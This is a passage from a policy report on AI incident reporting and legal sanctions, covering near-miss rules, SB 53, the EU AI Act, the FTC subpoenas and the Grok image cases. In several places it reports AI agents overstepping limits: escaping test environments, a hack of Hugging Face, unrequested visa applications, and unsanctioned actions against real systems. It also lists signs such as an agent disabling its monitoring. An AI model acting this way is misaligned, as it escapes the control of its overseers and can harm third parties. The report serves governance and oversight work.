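The EU's definition of a serious incident does not cover near-misses, and neither do most of California's categories. GovAI, the think tank that Hoefer cites, wants reporting systems to cover near-misses and encourage early, honest reports. California's law usually does not require a company to report an AI agent that almost escapes, and it offers little in return to companies that report one anyway.

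Other high-risk industries collect information about near-misses. The Basel II rules for banks treat them as evidence for managing risk, and international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of them, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

Abraham and colleagues propose extending Article 73 to every type of incident and having companies use common categories. They also suggest rewarding companies that disclose near-misses, either with protection from liability or with credit for good faith when regulators judge their conduct. Outside databases could help officials check what companies tell them.

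The difficulty is the number of reports, since the OECD's monitor has been adding roughly 700 entries a month from the news alone and a duty to report every incident could produce many more. The Frontier Model Forum would therefore leave near-misses to voluntary channels. A compromise would be to require reports of only the most serious near-misses, such as an agent's attempt to escape from a developer's control. This would produce far fewer reports than a general duty.

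The European code already offers some reassurance to companies that report early. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that reporting an incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is much weaker than the protection American pilots get for their reports to NASA. A company's report may still give the AI Office good reason to investigate it.

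### What compulsion costs

Legislators who intend to punish companies for not reporting incidents have a reason to define those incidents narrowly, because a company needs to know what the law requires and an official needs to prove that the company broke it. The American agencies that wrote October's voluntary guidance could include an agent that escaped inside its developer's own network, because no company would face a penalty for misjudging whether the escape was "significant".

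Mandatory reporting also encourages companies to write defensively. In California, a developer that admits a safeguard failed could reveal that it had not followed its own safety framework, which is a separate violation of SB 53. Its lawyers will therefore want to review the report, and the law lets them keep it short. Even subpoenas may not produce candid answers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

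Officials could rely less on a company's account by collecting some of the evidence automatically. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed exploring this in 2024, along with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Before anyone had time to write a careful explanation, technical records could show what an agent had done. But the records might contain users' private conversations, so officials would need strict limits on what they collected and who could see it.

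Laws are also slow to change. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and by July 2026 the most important incidents already fell outside it. The federal agencies published their new guidance less than three months after the Hugging Face hack, but California's legislators cannot move their bills forward until January 2027.

Officials then need people who can understand the reports. An emergency office without AI specialists might respond very well to a disaster but miss the significance of a one-paragraph report about a deceptive model. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Cal OES has recruited at least one of the guide's writers, Michael Chen.

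Reporting also costs companies money. They can only report what they detect, and automated monitoring misses a lot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards for testing and training had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that similar requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought they might be necessary.

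The main argument for compulsory reporting despite these drawbacks is that voluntary schemes only receive reports from companies willing to make them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026, and Anthropic told the government about its model's unwanted visa applications. Nobody can tell how many other developers had similar incidents and kept quiet. Some members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses, but the Future of Life Institute found that details of how they use the agreement were unclear.

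A legal duty can also make it easier for a willing company to report. If its competitors must disclose similar incidents, the company is less likely to look uniquely careless. This benefit depends on enforcement, because a company that reports again risks looking uniquely careless if others expect no penalty for staying silent.

Even a compulsory reporting deadline does little when the developer has not noticed the incident, as happened at first with the Hugging Face hack. Lawmakers would have to require companies to monitor their models, or count the deadline from when a company should have noticed the problem.

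### Attempts to widen California's law

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to make the law tougher. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. Its proposed definition of these incidents covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, The Next Web reported.

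OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face hack, but not an agent that broke out of a test and stayed on OpenAI's own network. The federal guidance can treat such an escape as a control incident. OpenAI's definition is better suited to protecting other companies than to learning about escapes before they do harm.

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and giving the state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had already signed laws to establish a register of AI auditors and independent organisations that verify AI safety. These laws could address ARI's complaint that nobody systematically checks what companies say, provided the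 auditors see evidence that the companies did not select.

Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill in December that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents and give a state agency emergency shutdown powers, Lost Coast Outpost reported. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, supports amending it. He proposed a stronger law in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it.

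The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would override the incident-reporting requirements in SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the bill does not make this override depend on the federal duties meant to replace the state ones. If a court struck down the federal duties, the override could survive, and developers might not have to report incidents to either the states or the federal government.

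## Legal sanctions: the Grok images and the US Federal Trade Commission inquiries

In 2026, authorities with enforcement powers acted on two problems that coordinating bodies were also addressing. In January, British and EU regulators and California's attorney general opened cases over sexualised images that people were making with Grok, while Japan's Cabinet Office could only ask X to improve its safeguards. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents of the kind that the Super Intelligence Force had just told companies to disclose. By early December, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a decision on Grok, and the FTC did not appear to have brought a case against either company.

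None of these authorities had to wait for a company to file an incident report. They also relied on laws about online content and consumer protection, which legislators had mostly not written with AI in mind.

### Who acted on Grok, and when

People used Grok on X to make at least 23,000 images that sexualised children in late 2025 and early 2026, according to an estimate cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). X at first held its users responsible, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences (quoted in *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, Indonesia Tribune, 2026).

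| Date in 2026 | What authorities did | What X or xAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users | – |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | – |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline expired | X replied to Ofcom, and limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X | – |
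| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI | Late that day, xAI announced steps to stop edits showing real people in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | California demanded that xAI stop producing the images; Japan announced its request to X | – |
| Week of 19 January | Ofcom sent X its first legally binding requests for information | – |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened a formal investigation | – |
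| 3 February | Britain's privacy regulator opened an investigation of X and xAI | – |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrowed its investigation | X had by then closed a gap in its age checks |

The dates make it hard to credit any one authority with the January changes. X restricted the image tool on the day of Ofcom's deadline, which was also the day after the Commission ordered it to preserve evidence. xAI made its bigger change on the day of California's announcement, but its engineers had probably started work on it earlier, since Ofcom had opened a formal case two days before and Malaysia and Indonesia had already restricted access to Grok.

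X and xAI made both changes before Ofcom had used its power to compel answers. The prospect of a large fine may have influenced them, but so may the bad publicity, which a coordinating body can also generate. The changes were also incomplete. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when the user said the subject had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

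The fix to the age checks is easier to attribute. While examining evidence, Ofcom discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving that the user was an adult. Ofcom raised this with X, which made "immediate changes", according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The Cyber Safety Review Board got Microsoft to correct its blog post in a similar way. In both cases, officials found a specific error and told the company, which fixed it without an order. But the flaw in the age checks had little to do with the reports about Grok that had started the investigation.

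### What British law covers

Ofcom is using the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks to assess the risk that people will see illegal content, take steps to prevent this, and remove such content quickly. Companies must also update that assessment before making a significant change to their service. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026), and can require specific changes. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from it.

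These powers apply only to some of what Grok does. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. If someone makes an illegal image in a private conversation with the standalone Grok app, no other user sees it through the app, and Grok may not have searched the internet to make it. Ofcom could therefore investigate how the images spread on X, but not how the app created them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains this limit and says only the government and parliament could change it. Ofcom kept questioning xAI, however, because the app might be breaking the separate rules on pornography and age checks.

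The investigation has been slow. Ofcom warned in February that such cases usually take months. On 14 October it set aside the questions about protecting children from harmful content, without reaching a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. By early December it had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out what Ofcom thought X had done wrong and give X a chance to respond before a final decision.

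### The European and Californian cases

The European Commission's investigation relies on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. X had published three annual risk reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical connections between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports, though X could argue that Grok is a separate product.

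The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026, and its other investigations suggest that a decision could take much longer. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and did not reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements until that day (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings about Grok in the second half of 2028.

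An earlier case suggests that a fine might lead X to change its conduct even while it contests the penalty. In late 2025, after a two-year investigation, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts they could trust. X went to court to have the decision annulled, but in July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan to correct the violations (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). In September, the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

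California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on state laws against non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, and on the unfair competition law that he later used against OpenAI. The maximum penalty under that law is $2,500 per violation, which is small compared with a fine set as a percentage of worldwide revenue, but the penalties would add up quickly if a court counted every image as a violation. Bonta's demand of 16 January was a cease-and-desist letter, which is a formal warning, and he would have had to go to court to force xAI to comply. It is unclear what has come of his investigation.

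The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools, which make images of people undressed. The ban took effect in early December, about eleven months after the scandal. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best response when the Commission has yet to enforce its existing ones. The ban does have one advantage over the Digital Services Act, because it targets the tool itself rather than the risk reports of the network the tool runs on.

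### What the FTC asked for

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and publicly confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, a day after the White House accord. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so the hack cannot have been the original reason for it.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Each demand was more than 50 pages long (Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi (2026), in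 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The legal basis is the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

This probably explains why the FTC wanted marketing materials as well as incident records. If a company advertised strong safeguards while its own logs showed agents repeatedly escaping from tests, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers. If the company had never promised to prevent escapes, and an agent's escape stayed on the company's own network, a case would be harder to bring because it is difficult to say which consumer was hurt.

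The FTC's power to punish is also more limited than its power to investigate. It can take a company to federal court for ignoring a civil investigative demand, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it usually obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek civil penalties if the company later violates it. An order can last for years and require outside assessments, so it may matter more to an AI company than a single fine would.

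OpenAI said in response to the subpoenas that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". The first reports contained no statement from Anthropic (Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expected to redesign its models.

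Anthropic also told investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thought the demands for testimony seemed to support this. The FTC said people at other companies had also received demands, which suggests otherwise, but outsiders cannot check this without the names. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman and a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, has accused AI companies of frightening the public to win rules that would keep out smaller competitors. A company that doubts his motives may give him only what the law requires.

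The inquiry has had no announced result so far, which is unsurprising because the formal demands began less than two months ago. OpenAI halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September, two days before the FTC confirmed the investigation, but it did so because of poor safety test results.

### What legal force adds to a request

The clearest benefit of legal sanctions is that they help regulators obtain documents. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, and another £30,000 for failing to answer a binding request for information. The second fine is small, but it gives even a company that has done nothing else wrong a reason to reply. Japan's officials had no such penalty available when companies declined to cooperate with their investigations.

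Testimony can reveal things that documents do not. Microsoft answered some of the Cyber Safety Review Board's questions in writing, which gave its lawyers time to choose the words. Executives testify to the FTC under oath, and the agency's lawyers can immediately follow up on a vague answer.

Orders and fines take the longest to arrive. Ofcom's online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, told a House of Lords committee in October that the regulator needs nearly as much evidence for an interim court order as for a full one, and that fines are hard to collect from foreign sites with no assets in Britain. He suggested that parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent, temporary measures itself (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). That power could have been useful in early January, when Grok was producing thousands of images an hour and Ofcom could only ask questions.

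Regulators often get results without issuing a fine. By January 2026, less than a year after the Online Safety Act's duties took effect, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines. It credited its enforcement with new age checks on pornography sites and better detection of child abuse images on file-sharing services. Ofcom also makes agreements with companies, such as one in which X accepted targets for reviewing reports of hateful and terrorist content. X met the targets in the first quarter, though Ofcom still had serious concerns about how X handled that content.

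Ongoing legal cases are a poor way to share lessons. Ofcom says it must follow strict rules about what it publishes. When someone filed a freedom of information request about X's risk assessments, Ofcom confirmed that it had imposed no penalty over them but withheld other information (Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act*). By contrast, the Cyber Safety Review Board published a detailed account of Microsoft's failures less than eight months after the government announced the review. The board could move faster partly because it was not deciding whether to punish anyone, so Microsoft had fewer rights to respond at each stage.

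The British and European laws were meant to prevent harm by requiring companies to assess risks in advance, but the authorities started asking about Grok only after the images had spread. They could have demanded X's risk assessment earlier, but they would have needed a reason to look, such as a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Lawsuits by states and private groups

OpenAI was already facing several lawsuits when it received the FTC's demands. A public interest law group sued it on 29 September over the Hugging Face hack, calling OpenAI's conduct an unfair business practice. Eight states sued it on 14 October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. xAI faces private claims that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and left out standard safeguards.

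Private lawsuits have some advantages over government action. Victims can win compensation, and they can sue without waiting for an official to take an interest. Courts can also make both sides hand over documents, some of which may become public at trial. But these cases can take years, and companies often settle them on confidential terms, so other developers learn little about what went wrong.

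### Do sanctions deter companies?

The best evidence comes from workplace safety, where regulators deal with thousands of similar sites. California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. Because the agency chose workplaces at random, this evidence is much stronger than a comparison of companies that got into trouble with companies that did not.

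Publicity can deter too. From 2009, the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a certain amount. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened after penalties just above and just below that amount. Other employers improved their compliance after a press release. The agency would have needed about 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

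This is encouraging for coordinating bodies, because most of them can publish. But each press release announced that inspectors had found violations and proposed a substantial penalty. Criticism from a body that cannot inspect companies or propose penalties may worry other companies less. Frontier AI also has only a handful of developers, so few others could learn from one company's example, and all of them would know about a serious incident anyway.

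*What Works?*, a wider review of 58 studies of corporate crime published by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues in 2016, found the most promising effects where authorities combined several measures, such as regular inspections, advice and penalties. The FTC inquiry is not backed by regular inspections, so a developer that hides an incident has less reason to expect that anyone will find out.

### Does the threat of punishment discourage candour?

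Companies and their lawyers often say that the threat of punishment discourages reporting, and some evidence supports them. In 2001 Denmark changed its aviation law to make air traffic controllers report incidents, while protecting them from punishment for most of what they reported. Controllers filed 15 reports the year before and about 980 in the first year of the new system. The law made both changes at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the increase. It does show that a country can require people to report incidents and also protect them when they do.

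The evidence from companies is less one-sided. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that industrial sites were more likely to report themselves if the government had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Fear of the regulator seemed to encourage reporting, and so did protection from it, as with the waiver for American pilots.

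Admitting a mistake may not always increase liability, either. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, according to a 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall. An AI company also differs from a hospital because its incidents can affect people and organisations it has never dealt with and could not easily compensate privately.

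As far as is publicly known, the FTC has not offered any protection in its AI inquiry for incidents that a company disclosed voluntarily. It also planned to seek information from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Developers give METR access by agreement, and some may show its testers less if what the testers see can be used in an enforcement case.

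This sort of information can reach a court within days. On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Two days later, Florida's attorney general cited that report in asking a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. This gives companies another reason not to search their past tests too thoroughly, though a company that chose not to search could look much worse in court.

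## The design choices compared

The table below compares ten arrangements for learning about risks and incidents. Only the EU's AI Office belongs to an institution that can itself fine the company that sends a report.

| Body | Legal basis | Source of information | Power to demand it | Protection for reporters | Publication | Link to an enforcer | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Agreement with the FAA, a federal regulation and FAA policy | Individual aviation workers | None | Names removed; limits on FAA penalties | De-identified reports | FAA funds it and fixes many hazards | Since 1976 |
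| US Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order and department charter | Companies and agencies that agreed to talk | None | No immunity | Full reports | Advice to a cabinet secretary | 2022 to 2025 |
| UK Central AI Risk Function | Ministers' decision | Government departments | None | None announced | Register unpublished | Regulators keep their own powers | Since 2023 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | Its own tests, by agreement | None | None in law | Some findings | Talks to Ofcom | Since 2023, renamed once |
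| Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters | Act of parliament | Ministries and companies | Can ask; no penalty for refusing | None announced | Some studies | Its members run ministries with powers | Since 2025 |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Presidential decision | AI companies | None | None announced | None yet | FTC chairman helps lead it | Since October 2026 |
| US testing centre at NIST | Administrative decision | Its own tests and voluntary reports | None | None announced | Some evaluations | No formal link | Since 2023, renamed twice |
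| OECD monitor | Intergovernmental organisation | News articles | None | Does not apply | Public database | None | Running |
| California's emergency services office | State law | Developers and the public | Law requires reports | Exempt from public records law | Yearly summary from 2027 | Attorney general can seek penalties | Since January 2026 |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Developers | Documents, information and model access | Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing | No incident reports so far | Part of the Commission, which can fine | Reporting duty since 2025, fines since 2026 |

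Ten cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, but they do not suggest that legal power alone brings in information. NASA's system receives a steady flow of voluntary reports, while California's law apparently did not cover the best-known incidents of 2026.

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven features, including their goals, who sends and receives reports, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report is made. Whether the body running the system survives is also worth comparing, as the fate of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows.

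### A company's decision to report

A simple model helps to show how some of these features interact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A company that knows about an incident reports it if

c < b + qS

where

- c is the cost of reporting, including legal fees, bad publicity and the risk that somebody uses the report against the company;
- b is the benefit of reporting, such as goodwill or technical help;
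- q is the chance that somebody discovers the concealment; and
- S is the loss the company suffers if they do.

Suppose reporting would cost a company $2 million and bring it a benefit of $0.3 million, and concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered. The company reports only if discovery would cost it more than $17 million, because a 10% chance of losing $17 million equals the $1.7 million net cost of reporting. If a protection rule cuts the cost of reporting to $0.2 million, below the benefit, the company reports even if discovery would cost it nothing.

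Real penalties vary greatly in how far they close that $1.7 million gap. The next table assumes that officials always impose the maximum fine and that the company loses nothing else:

| Rule | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Even certain discovery is not enough |
| Japan's proposed bill | About $628,000 | Even certain discovery is not enough |
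| EU AI Act, for a company with a turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | About 0.3%, counting a euro as a dollar |

Concealment can also lead to lawsuits, lost customers and, under Japan's bill, prison, so the smaller fines still have some use. But on these numbers, most of the pressure would have to come from something other than fines. One option is to make discovery more likely: if auditors and whistleblowers raised q from 10% to 50%, the loss needed would fall from $17 million to $3.4 million.

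The model's biggest omission is incidents that companies never detect. If a developer's agents cause 20 incidents and the developer notices five, it can report at most five, whatever penalties or protections apply.

The company also decides how hard to look for incidents. In the first example, each incident it found and reported would cost it a net $1.7 million. Suppose a court would be more lenient towards a company that did not know about an incident, so that an undetected incident would cost $5 million if it came to light, again with a 10% chance. The expected loss is then only $0.5 million, so the company saves money by not looking. A law that punishes concealment harshly but excuses ignorance could therefore discourage monitoring.

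Companies overlook many incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

The model also assumes that a company is watching the AI system. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model would probably have no record of an attack, so officials would depend on victims and researchers to report it. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting partly for this reason.

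### One incident under four definitions

The unwanted visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted are a good test of the definitions because the basic facts are clear and nobody is known to have been hurt. The model submitted one in May 2026 and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

| Definition | Does the episode fit? | Would it lead to a report? |
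|---|---|---|
| OECD | Probably as a hazard | No duty; the monitor would have to find it in the news |
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Almost certainly not | Not required |
| US federal guidance | Probably as a control incident | Invited, but not required |

The OECD's definition of an incident requires harm. Its monitor applied this rule to another case in June 2026, when the US government banned foreign use of Anthropic's newest models and the company disabled them for all users. The entry, *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), classifies the case as a hazard because the danger was plausible but nobody had reported any harm. The visa applications would probably get the same label.

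In California, only the deception category could apply. Public accounts do not suggest that the model deceived Anthropic to evade its monitoring, and twenty incomplete forms did little to increase the risk of a catastrophe.

The episode apparently caused none of the harms in the EU's definition, and it does not look like a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice. The model was still in testing, so the European duty might not have covered it anyway.

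The American guidance fits much better. Anthropic had limited the task to a practice form, and neither the company nor an attacker had told the model to go further. Hoefer also thinks the episode looks like a control incident. The main doubt is whether it was "significant", but even if it was not, it could still be a near-miss, which the agencies also want to hear about. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend limiting agents to a strict list of permitted network connections where possible, which could have kept this model away from the State Department's website.

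*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* raises the question of whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. This case could count as one, two or twenty incidents, and the choice would affect any statistics and perhaps any penalty. The application in May matters most for prevention. If Anthropic had found and fixed the cause before August, it might have prevented the other 19, but it is unclear when the company discovered the May application.

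### Separating the collector from the enforcer

When reports go to an enforcer, a company takes a greater risk by reporting, because the report may start a case, but also by concealing information, because the enforcer can investigate and impose penalties.

Whether protection or a larger fine works better depends on how likely outsiders are to find out. If an agent escapes onto its developer's internal network and goes no further, they may never learn of it. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery, even a $600 million penalty adds only $0.6 million to the expected cost of concealment, which is less than the $1.7 million gap in the example. Protection is therefore likely to bring in more reports of internal near-misses than a larger fine would.

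Aviation's experience is consistent with this, but NASA's independence would matter much less without the rule that stops the FAA from using the reports. California also separates the office that receives reports from the one that enforces the law, but it has no such rule, so the separation gives developers little reassurance. A legal limit on how officials use a report probably matters more than which office receives it.

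The main objection to protecting people who report is that an enforcer may learn of dangerous conduct and be unable to act. The rules for pilots address this by excluding accidents and crimes from protection. A reporting system for AI could do the same, protecting reports of near-misses and leaving serious harm to ordinary enforcement. Research on companies that report their own environmental violations also suggests that enforcement and immunity can work together.

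### Confidential or public reports

Publishing details of an incident helps companies that were not involved in it. The best recent example is the searches that followed OpenAI's disclosure, which showed other developers what sort of behaviour to look for. If OpenAI had reported confidentially instead, the agency would have had to pass on the details quickly to get the same result.

Publication also makes reporting more expensive, as Anthropic found when the police and the White House criticised it in October.

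It may be better to publish different parts of a report at different times. Officials could publish the technical pattern, such as how an agent left its test environment, as soon as developers had fixed the flaw. Evidence of what engineers knew, and when, could stay confidential for longer. The drawback is that the public would have to wait to learn whether the company had been careless.

Government testers can be more open than companies about incidents in their own tests. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, which has a reputation to protect but no shareholders or customers, published an account of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. It recorded 19 such events across ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The account also shows that a coordinating body can collect first-hand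 evidence about incidents without waiting for a company to report one.

Private exchanges between developers are a third option. The Future of Life Institute found that the agreement among some Frontier Model Forum members covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to or manipulation of models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A model that files visa applications without being told to does not clearly fall into any of these categories. Even if it did, victims and smaller developers outside the agreement might not hear about it.

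Publishing part of Britain's AI risk register raises fewer difficulties because the register contains the government's own estimates, so companies are unlikely to become less candid.

### Broad or narrow definitions

The laws in California and Europe use narrow definitions, while the voluntary American guidance uses a broad one. Many proposals would keep this division. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes one in which companies would have to report deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near-misses and operational failures would be voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad compulsory reporting could discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early warnings.

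Under that proposal, legislators would create a new reporting duty. It would not have required Anthropic to report the visa applications, and probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, even though these incidents made many people want such a duty.

A broad reporting duty can still be precise. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives an example from nuclear power. In 2024 an American operator had to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a plant's secondary containment, which helps stop radiation from escaping after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign that a meltdown was coming. The duty depended on whether the equipment worked, so the operator did not have to judge whether a disaster was plausible.

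AI rules could likewise list events that technical logs would show, such as an agent reaching the internet from an isolated test, using a password nobody gave it, or disabling the software that monitors it. A rule like this would have covered the Hugging Face hack without any argument over whether the models had deceived OpenAI. It might have missed the visa applications, since that model used an ordinary public website. Officials would need to update the list often and keep a voluntary channel for reporting failures nobody had expected.

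### Statute or executive order

The Cyber Safety Review Board and Biden's compulsory reporting requirement show the risk of relying on an executive order. But NASA's reporting system has operated since 1976 under an agreement, a regulation and FAA policy, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no statutory basis, continued after a change of governing party.

Political support probably explains much of the difference. Many thousands of pilots benefit from the FAA's waiver and would complain if they lost it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's work mainly benefited customers of companies such as Microsoft, and few of them would have noticed when it stopped.

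Laws are also slow to change, as California found with SB 53. A sensible compromise would be for legislators to establish the body, its right to demand information and the protection for those who report, and let officials revise the list of reportable events. The EU already does part of this, since its law creates the duty to report and a code of practice sets the deadlines. But an administration hostile to the law could quietly shorten the list.

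### High rank or technical independence

Japan's headquarters and the American Super Intelligence Force have unusually senior members, who can settle a dispute between departments in one meeting. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the American task force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Senior politicians may lose interest when another crisis arrives and have reasons to delay embarrassing findings. Independent specialists can do the technical work, but their expertise gives them little protection when a government no longer wants advice, as the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows.

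The White House has also given technical work to the NSA, which is close to power but works mostly in secret. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Trump's June 2026 executive order told the agency to develop a classified process for assessing how useful AI models could be to hackers. Companies cannot opt out of this oversight. The NSA also defines the "covered frontier models" whose developers the government asks for access 30 days before publication. Because developers can refuse, the NSA would presumably be unable to assess some models until their release. Classification also prevents other developers and potential victims from learning much from the results.

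The most promising combination is a technical body with direct access to a senior politician and permission to publish without that politician's approval. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of this. Its directors' November letter reached the prime minister and influenced what he told MPs, but he decided whether to publish it.

### Promotion and safety in one body

Governments have some good reasons to let the same officials promote AI and study its risks. Companies may give those officials better access, and officials who understand the industry may write more practical guidance. At the launch of the September accord, Vance praised the Trump administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

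A government that promotes AI can still restrict an AI company, as the same administration did in June when it banned foreign use of Anthropic's newest models. But that decision concerned national security, which gives officials a strong reason to act even if doing so causes some harm to the industry. A false police tip or a study of AI's effects on workers offers less political reward, so it may be easier to ignore.

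The conflict matters most when officials choose which incidents to investigate and which findings to publish. An agency that promotes AI could keep testing models, as long as a separate body could start investigations and publish the results. Either of the AI investigation boards proposed in Congress could fill this role.

### How rare compulsory reporting is

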